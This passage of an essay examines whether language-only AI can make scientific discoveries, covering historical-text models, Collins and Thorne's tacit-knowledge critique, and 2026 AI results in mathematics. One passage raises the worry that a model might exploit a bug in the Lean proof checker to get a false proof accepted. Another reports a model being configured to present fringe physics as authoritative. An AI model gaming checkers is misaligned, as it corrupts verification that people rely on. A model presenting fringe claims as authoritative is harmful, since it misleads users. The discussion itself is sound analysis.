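A 1911 cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's claim. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with a complete library from 1911 could read about the jump and would only have to do the later work, which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. To test the jump itself, the text would have to end before Einstein's 1907 review.

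Failing such a test would also show little about whether a system was intelligent, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A success would be striking, especially because a model trained on old books and journals is close to a text-only system, unlike today's leading models.

Several groups have built models like this. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's lift thought experiment. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model did not develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. Newton had already proposed that light consists of small particles,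 so the idea may have come partly from old books. And if a model succeeded after being given the lift thought experiment, the prompt would already have contained the most important hint.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They want to find out whether models like it can anticipate later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. The model had never read about digital computers, but after seeing example Python programs, it wrote some correct ones of its own. So far, these have all been single simple lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some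 understanding of what it means to reverse an operation.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on old text with two modern ones on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Date of text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
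| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are unfair to the older models because they use words or facts that nobody knew in 1900. Even so, a system that does little better than chance on the harder school questions was unlikely to discover general relativity. Its failure is almost no evidence about whether a much stronger model could do so without a body.

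### Leaks and scarce data

An old-text test is worthless if the answer gets into the training data, and keeping it out is difficult. Library scans contain modern catalogue notes, and new editions of old books have recent introductions and footnotes. Talkie's developers filtered its data for anachronisms, but the model can still name the president of the United States in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A single modern preface to a physics book could spoil the result. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for one of the GPT-1900 models, states that the standard version was trained on some text written after 1900 and presents this model as a stricter alternative.

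Leaks can also occur after pretraining, when developers teach a model to answer questions, usually with modern examples of good answers. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead, but then had a current Claude model judge the answers, and an earlier version of talkie began to answer in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They required every word of a training answer to come from the historical passage it was based on, except for a short list of function words such as "the". Few of those passages show how to work through a long physics problem.

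A cheaper way to avoid leaks is to test ordinary models on research published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) does this with research papers, and its agents "falter" on newer ones. However, the date is only a rough guide to what a model has seen, because parts of a new paper's argument may have appeared earlier. The method also cannot test models on the great discoveries of the past, whose importance is already clear.

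Old text is also scarce. If the largest models learn from about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, and a token is roughly four bytes, then talkie's 260 billion tokens are about 1% of that amount and TypewriterLM's 54 billion are about 0.2%. Very little of TypewriterLM's text comes from scientific papers. The Royal Society's papers make up 70 million tokens, or 0.13%, although some of the books in the collection are also about science. Both collections are mostly or entirely in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he argued with published in German.

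Much of the text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which is another way for modern knowledge to leak into the training data.

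Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those of late 2026, which owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. Practising on formal proofs may close part of this gap, since it could make a model much better at reasoning without showing it any physics from after the cutoff. The geometry that Grossmann showed Einstein had been in print since about 1900, so developers could include it in the training data without revealing general relativity.

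## Whether science depends on knowledge that is never written down

Even a complete library of the physics printed before 1907 would leave out what physicists said to each other. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no list of references, but at the end he thanks Besso, with whom he had discussed the problem. Harry Collins, the sociologist who objected to BACON, thinks missing conversations are a problem for every language model, however much text it is trained on. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that new science begins as talk within small groups of experts, and that models learn only from what someone later writes down.

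### The laser with a short lead

In Collins and Thorne's account, somebody has an unusual idea. A small group of specialists argues about it, mostly in conversation, and most such ideas go no further. If an idea survives, its supporters write more and more of it down until textbooks state it as fact. Much of what the group knows at the start is tacit knowledge, which people use and pass on without having stated it explicitly.

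One of Collins's examples is the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser from around 1970 that works at atmospheric pressure. It needs a sudden burst of electricity from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Because the capacitor is heavy, someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a lead up to the laser's top electrode, but the laser would then fail. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. Newcomers who copied them could succeed without knowing why the position mattered.

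The upside-down mounting mattered because it kept the lead short. Every wire has some inductance, which opposes changes in current, and a longer wire has more. The time a capacitor takes to discharge through a wire grows roughly with the square root of the inductance, so with nine times the inductance the discharge takes about three times as long. In a gas at atmospheric pressure, a slow discharge tends to become a spark instead of exciting the gas evenly. Laser builders generally began to explain the difference this way only later, although the inventor of the mounting had probably thought of it. In 1974 Collins reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

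A model trained on the circuit diagrams of the time would have been no better off than the people who failed, but electrical engineering textbooks covered inductance, so a very careful reader could in principle have worked out what the diagrams omitted. Collins and Thorne accept that people can write down this kind of tacit knowledge once they understand it. But they argue that researchers keep creating more of it, so the written record is always behind.

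### The paper that ten physicists would not study

In late 2010 a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a published paper. If the paper was correct, a billion-dollar international project to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, was bound to fail. The project's largest detector, LIGO in the United States, sends laser light along 4-kilometre vacuum tubes to detect minute changes in their relative length. Clapham argued that such a detector could not work if the light travelled in a vacuum.

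In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes sending the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists. Of the ten who replied, none had heard of it or meant to study it further, though one called it "professionally done". Only one said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds, because it disagreed with calculations he had done years before.

The others relied mostly on different signs. Four mentioned that Clapham cited himself heavily, along with a few papers from the same journal or other little-known ones. Several had seen too many attacks on relativity to take another one seriously. The two who knew the journal said it published papers that could not pass ordinary review. Collins infers that outsiders cannot easily make such judgements, since they do not know which journals and authors a specialist should know. An experienced physicist from another field looked Clapham up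 online and saw "no obvious red flags".

The ten physicists were right about LIGO, which detected gravitational waves in September 2015. But several of their reasons relied on public information. A paper's reference list shows its self-citations, and the journal's website shows how often it publishes the same few authors. One or two of the physicists had searched the web before answering. A model with a search tool could make the same checks, although it would still have to judge how much self-citation is too much.

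Collins gives a more serious example of how relying on reading can mislead people. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, urged members of parliament to look on the internet for evidence that the drug AZT was dangerous. Doctors in other countries were giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV to protect their babies. By then, mainstream specialists hardly disagreed about its short-term use in pregnancy, but papers critical of the drug made it look as if experts were still arguing.

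In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make Mbeki's mistake. They asked about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Fringe physicists often claim to have derived it from pure mathematics. Two experts gave GPT-5.1's answers to five questions marks between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins and colleagues then gave a copy of the model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. On at least four of the five questions, neither expert gave the altered version more than 1.

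The low marks show that whoever sets up a chatbot can easily mislead its users. The model had been instructed not to distinguish fringe physics from the mainstream, so these marks are not evidence that it can't. The high marks suggest that it usually can when the question is settled. Collins and colleagues think this is because mainstream science dominates what people write about technical subjects. They are probably right, but this also means that a reader can learn much of the consensus without meeting any physicists.

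They fooled models more successfully with an invented discovery. They told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000, and asked for a paper about it. Only one or two responses mentioned that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the pair. If the black hole does not spin, the gravitational waves reach only about 4 hertz before the neutron star plunges in, and LIGO detects very little below 10 hertz.

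Both facts are in print, so a lack of access to physicists' conversations does not explain the failure. The models were trained on enough text to object, but they did not use that information when a request took the discovery for granted. This is a weakness in a scientific assistant, but not the one Collins's theory describes.

### Hypernormal science

Collins thinks some research does not depend on this kind of insider judgement. In what he calls "hypernormal" science, specialists agree so completely about what exists and how to study it that a student has absorbed the agreement by the end of a PhD. The remaining work consists of many well-defined puzzles. Time and money limit progress, and nobody needs to persuade colleagues to see the subject differently. Molecular biology is his main example. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions at the research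 front of such a science, and they think the share of science that is hypernormal may be growing.

That is a large concession, given how much money and effort go into molecular biology. It is also hard to know in advance that a field has run out of surprises. In 1976 most molecular biologists assumed that a gene was an unbroken stretch of DNA. The next year two groups found that genes in an animal virus are interrupted by sections that the cell cuts out of its working copies, and the same soon proved true of most human genes. Biologists needed a new concept, and in 1978 Walter Gilbert named the interrupting sections "introns".

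In his September 2026 essay, Collins places intelligence in groups, not in individual brains. Nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how it changes. A person who joins a group absorbs its knowledge much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. In the introduction, Collins applies this to the frontier of science, where a community has to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. He concludes that AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery" unless it is involved with practising scientists.

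Coining a word is easy, so the claim has to be about forming a useful concept and getting others to adopt it. The history of science suggests that this often happens in conversation, but it can also happen in writing. Michael Faraday got the words "anode" and "cathode" in 1834 from letters he exchanged with the scholar William Whewell. Collins and Thorne could count those letters as conversation, since they count emails between people who have already got to know each other face to face. But letters and emails are still text, and a model can read them if somebody provides them.

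AI agents that work together may also develop their own vocabulary. In the blog post *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, the linguist Tony Thorne (2026) discusses a report that agents had invented terms, which other agents then learned and spread. This evidence is weak because the post relies on ChatGPT's summary of the report, and because private shorthand is very different from a concept like the intron. If the report is correct, though, a group need not consist of people to invent shared language.

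### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne test their theory with the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show host has put a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to B. The contestant should switch, because the chance that the car is behind A is still 1/3, while the chance that it is behind B is now 2/3.

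In 2023 the data scientist Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's example, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

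They therefore needed a variation that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they told 20 models that a few survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play the game, and asked whether the contestant should change boxes. All 20 advised switching. Seven answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none raised the possibility that it might change what the contestant wanted. Claude's answer mentioned the "limited resources" but treated the mathematics as the same.

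Collins and Thorne then put the question to people. They received 14 replies and kept ten. All ten respondents raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car. Goats give milk, and a car is not much use without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of hiding one, or take the goat in C if the rules allow it. One person chose C. Two of the ten noticed the change in the story but still got the probabilities wrong, saying that A and B were equally likely to hide a goat.

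The four discarded replies make little difference to the contrast between people and models. Two gave no explanation, and two disputed the answer to the original puzzle. Even if none of these four people had thought of the goat's value, 10 of the 14 people would have, compared with none of the 20 models.

The different instructions matter more. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse, while the models received only the altered version. Someone who has just heard the answer to a puzzle, and then hears the puzzle again with one new detail, will naturally suppose that the detail is there for a reason. The models undoubtedly "knew" the original, but they did not have the same hint that the difference mattered to the questioner.

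It is also unclear whether switching is a mistake. The survivors had agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the car is the prize, and they might have been playing for fun. With glass doors, the contestant can see which answer is right, but after an apocalypse the right answer depends on what the contestant wants. The best reply is probably to say so, as several of the people did.

The 20 models were not independent of one another, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini. All of them date from April 2025 or earlier, before most of the advances in reasoning that this debate now concerns. Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two of publication. Asking today's models the same question would prove little, because the paper may be in their training data. A useful retest would need several new puzzles of the same kind,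 and would give people and models the same introduction.

The result also fits the theory less well than it seems to. Plenty of novels and films describe a world without petrol in which people depend on livestock, so the models did not need access to private conversations to infer that goats might be valuable. They failed to use this written knowledge, apparently because the familiar solution was so strongly associated with the puzzle. Collins and Thorne call this "overshadowing" and acknowledge that it could explain the result.

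### Whether any success could count against the theory

Collins and Thorne argue that models seem cleverer over time mainly because humans keep writing down more answers. A model's failure at a new puzzle supports this claim, and if a later model solves the puzzle, they can say that people had discussed it in the meantime. Neither outcome can count against the theory unless someone checks what was in the model's training data.

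One result in Collins and Thorne's paper is awkward for their argument. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, though probably few people had written about that version. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The simplest explanation is that it had learned from the glass doors the more general rule that visible clues override the usual calculation. People generalise from examples in the same way, and we usually call it understanding when they do.

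The theory makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as they are given new kinds of question that nobody has discussed in writing. Researchers can test this by writing puzzles after a model's training has ended, keeping them private, and comparing older models with newer ones. If the newer models do better, discussion of those particular puzzles cannot be the reason. The private ARC-AGI tasks come close to such a test, and newer models did far better on them, but models could get practice on similar puzzles.

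Reinforcement learning with a proof checker such as Lean also improves models without any new human writing about each problem. Open problems are a stricter test, because no one has published a solution the model could have learned from.

Collins and Thorne also reply that if computers do make original contributions in some field, that field "must be close to being" hypernormal. If the word is used this way, no discovery could count against the theory. For a fair test, Collins would have to say beforehand which fields are hypernormal. He has named molecular biology, and he clearly does not regard the early search for gravitational waves as an example. If a model working from published papers made an important conceptual advance in a field that specialists still argued about, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

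The paper's conclusion is more cautious than some of its earlier pages. It accepts that better architectures and training also improve models, and claims only that one class of apparent improvements comes mainly from human writing. That claim is very likely true, but it does not imply that the rest of the improvement is an illusion.

### How Collins learned to talk physics

The strongest reply to Collins's argument comes from his own earlier work. In the 1990s he began to spend more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group. He could not do their calculations, build their apparatus or contribute to their papers. But after years of informal conversation, he could discuss technical questions with them and often judge the answers. He called this interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it.

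*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reports part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the 4-kilometre detector would be a hundred times as sensitive just because it was a hundred times as long. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light that the larger detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce noise of its own, though he considered this a technical problem and not a fundamental one. Collins was drawing on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he had to know enough to see which question to ask.

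The idea grew out of an older dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. In reply, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins thought both were partly right. A society of beings with no knees would never have developed our concept of a chair, but one such being, brought up among people who sit, could learn to talk about chairs as they do. So a language needs a community that engages in the practices it describes, but an individual can learn it by talking with that community.

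Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has learned a specialty only through talk could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe this when they began testing it, and expected to find a limit in experiments with blind people. Instead, blind people did much better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind, presumably because blind people spend their lives in conversation with the sighted.

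### The two imitation games

Collins tested himself with a version of Turing's imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other specialists read the answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins. The rules excluded mathematical questions and removed stylistic clues, so the game tested his understanding of the subject and not his ability to do physics.

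By 2015 he had spent much less time with the group and thought his knowledge had faded. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second, more elaborate game with eight questions. One question was which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table shows the average totals from two groups of markers.

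| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Physicists and astronomers in related fields | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins nearly as highly as their own colleagues and well above physicists from the same department who worked on other subjects. This suggests that a physics degree helped less than years of talking with specialists. The social scientists who marked the answers in the last column could hardly tell anyone apart, which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's expertise by whether it impresses outsiders. The groups were tiny, though, with only one person in Collins's row.

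Collins lost some marks for an outdated answer about putting detectors underground. Masses moving near a detector pull slightly on its mirrors, and Collins thought the main source of this disturbance was air moved by the wind, which a shallow tunnel would avoid. Physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground were the more serious problem, and avoiding them meant digging much deeper. Collins blames his mistake on a lack of recent contact with the group. But he also quotes a 2011 review article that states the newer view, so in this case he could have learned it by reading.

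Other losses were harder to repair. In the first two days after LIGO's discovery in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails about it from 45 people. He knew only about 20 of them, and estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he didn't know the sender, he often could not tell how seriously to take the email. One physicist told him that a very weird argument was "perhaps not so weird" considering who had made it. His experience with the emails is better evidence for his theory than the Monty Hall puzzle, because he had the full text and still missed part of its meaning.

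### Giving a model access to the conversation

If Collins could learn all this through talk, understanding a specialty cannot require a body or a laboratory. He would still say he differs from a language model, because he grew up in human society and took part in the group's conversations. In the 1990s he held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised in this way. A model trained on published papers has not been exposed to the conversations that made him an expert.

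That reflects what people have given the models so far. Research groups already hold many meetings by video and argue in emails and group chats, and software can transcribe what they say. A group could let a model read several years of these records, join the discussion and ask questions when it was unsure. It could learn who had been right before and whose objections colleagues tended to ignore. Transcripts would lose some gestures and tones of voice, and physicists might be less frank with a machine listening, but the model would still have far more information than journals provide.

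Collins and Thorne themselves can imagine placing a model in a community of gravitational-wave physicists and having it learn as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacked one too. They also warn that adding large amounts of unselected speech to models' training data would be dangerous, because scientific groups keep their discussions reliable partly by deciding who may take part. This is a sensible argument for choosing the conversations carefully, but it gives no reason to think that a model could not learn from them.

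Passing Collins's game would not by itself make a system a scientist, since Collins could talk physics for years without being able to do any. But he could not do a calculation, while current models calculate very well. He also could not help build the apparatus, and a text-only system could do so only by giving instructions to people or robots. A model with his understanding of the group and a theorist's mathematical skill might be able to contribute to the group's papers.

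Collins's standards would not require such a model to be conscious. He says in his essay that everyone he has met might be a zombie with no inner life, and that a good enough imitation would satisfy him. He denies only that machines have achieved such an imitation yet.

Collins and Evans add that a specialty's language would wither or become distorted if its speakers lost touch with the people who practise it. A group of text-only systems that talked only to each other would therefore struggle to run an experimental science for long. A system that kept talking to experimenters would be in much the same position as Collins, who managed for years.

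## What language models have proved in mathematics

Mathematicians don't depend on experiments, and a finished proof is a text, so if a system that works only in language can do original research in any subject, it should be able to do it in mathematics. By December 2026, language models had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, along with many less famous ones.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

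On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Outsiders mostly cannot verify this, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

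*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The paper estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, probably less than a mathematician's salary for the time a hard problem takes.

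About a fifth of the results (78) are counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. A long enough search can find a counterexample by chance, but most of the other results are general proofs, which have to cover every case. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists one titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough, and mathematicians have known since 2018 that four are not, so ruling out five leaves six or seven as the minimum.

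A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which spoiled an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen other manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research at this level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about a rush to put everything into computer-checked form, but agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

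### What a computer check adds

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a formal proof. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some code for Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against the same fixed rules whether a person or a language model wrote it.

A reader still has to check what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any proof of it. An error that made a statement easier to prove than the intended theorem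 would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of it.

Of 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did more. Xena has no particular reason to expect errors in the rest, but as of November nobody had checked all the statements.

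The checker could also have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner has seen no AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

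With these precautions, a formally checked proof of a theorem nobody had proved before is a real success, however the model arrived at it. Most other evidence about AI is less certain, because a chatbot's fluent answer may fool a reader and a test score may come from leaked questions.

### A fluid that breaks down

In September, a month before it posted the manuscripts, OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

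∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity u. The right side adds up pressure, friction and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine explains that the official problem allows an outside force if it is also smooth. OpenAI's system found a breakdown of this kind. TVP World reports that the system used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to a century of work for a single agent, and produced both a written proof and a Lean version.

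OpenAI's result answers one official version of the question, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts it as the second Millennium problem anyone has solved. It does not show that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. People also dispute where the approach came from. According to Willison, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year with AI models from both companies when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then learned that an OpenAI team was using a similar approach. Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem would choose the forced version within days, since hardly anyone else was working on it. OpenAI denies all the allegations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,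 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

If someone did point OpenAI's system towards the forced version, the proof is still valid, but a person made one of the most important choices.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof's history is fairly well documented, so it shows more clearly who did what.

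The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t (strictly, integrating it) gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. In 1859 Riemann linked the error in this estimate to the zeros of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

extended to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no finite value. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, every zero has real part ½. If so, the error is always less than √x ln x ÷ 8π once x reaches 2,657.

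| Numbers up to | Primes | Estimate | Error | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 550 |
| One billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | 26,075 |
| One trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |

A longer table could only make the hypothesis more plausible, because it covers every x.

In August an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole problem. It failed, but it built on decades of human research to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains a subagent's transcript from this kind of work. Another Claude wrote the subagent's instructions, which suggested a way to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line. The subagent worked for three and a half hours,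 made 53 tool calls and did not use the internet. It found that the suggested approach did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not mentioned.

A human had more influence on the full proof. Alpöge had hoped to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and he chose the starting point. It was a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a similar problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 20-fold zero at each solution, there can be at most 50 solutions. Mathematicians show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

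Alpöge saw how two ideas might work together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a comparable case of the real problem. This led him and Claude to "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain would supply a little of the missing repetition. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. By the end, Alpöge says, Claude was far ahead of him, partly because the proof used an area of number theory he did not know well. They put the proof together over about six weeks.

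Alpöge himself divided the credit this way, and he works for the company that makes Claude, though someone trying to take the credit himself would probably have given a different account. Nobody has shown that Claude could have done it without him, or with a mathematician who had no idea where to start.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old. The new parts seem to be the way the proof connects them and some ideas from the simplified setting. That would fit Mullainathan's description of the Erdős result as a combination of existing ideas, but so would much good human mathematics. It is too early to tell whether the proof contains a concept that other mathematicians will want to name and use.

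### A proof that people can trust before they understand it

Alpöge published 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines in total, instead of an ordinary paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have written in total. By the next day, the volunteers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, and that two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. Several independent checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the proof.

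Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the conclusion as an assumption.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Within two days, Rubinstein (2026) had written a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen more classical statements but does not prove any of them outright, and it still takes some steps from the Lean code. A shortened formal proof followed on 25 November. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that the proof gives people no insight was therefore fair in the proof's first week. Deutsch might call this a correct prediction without an explanation. The comparison with AlphaFold is limited, though, because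 a proof contains every step of the reasoning and AlphaFold's output does not.

### Whether the systems worked only in language

These systems were language-based in only some of the four senses. They worked on the problems as text and produced text, including code. But like the other leading models of 2026, they were not pure text predictors, and at least Claude had also learned from images. At least some had tools, as the subagent's 53 tool calls show.

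Training on photographs seems unlikely to have helped with theta lifts, though it might have helped a little with colouring a plane or picturing a fluid. The results are therefore very strong evidence that a system can do first-rate mathematics through language, and slightly weaker evidence that it could learn to do so from text alone.

Lean also gives a model a source of correction other than human writing. In chemistry, experiments provide such correction, but they take longer and use up materials.

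### Questions that nobody had answered in writing

Collins and Thorne expected models to fail when they met new kinds of question that nobody had written about. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran something close to a direct test of this. Their challenge, First Proof, consisted of ten problems from their own research whose solutions had never been online. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five within the week allowed; OpenAI had first claimed six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least two of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

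In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials expands or shrinks every small region by the same factor, another set of polynomials can always undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians confirmed the disproof. No model could have learned that answer from human writing, because most people who wrote about the conjecture believed it.

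The results refute the claim that models fail on any question that people have not already answered in writing. They do not refute the weaker claim that models need a large written literature on the subject. Mathematicians had discussed all the famous problems at length, including what had gone wrong in earlier attempts, and the models could draw on that. Doctoral students can draw on the same literature, yet nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week before the proof, forecasters still did not expect one until 2035.

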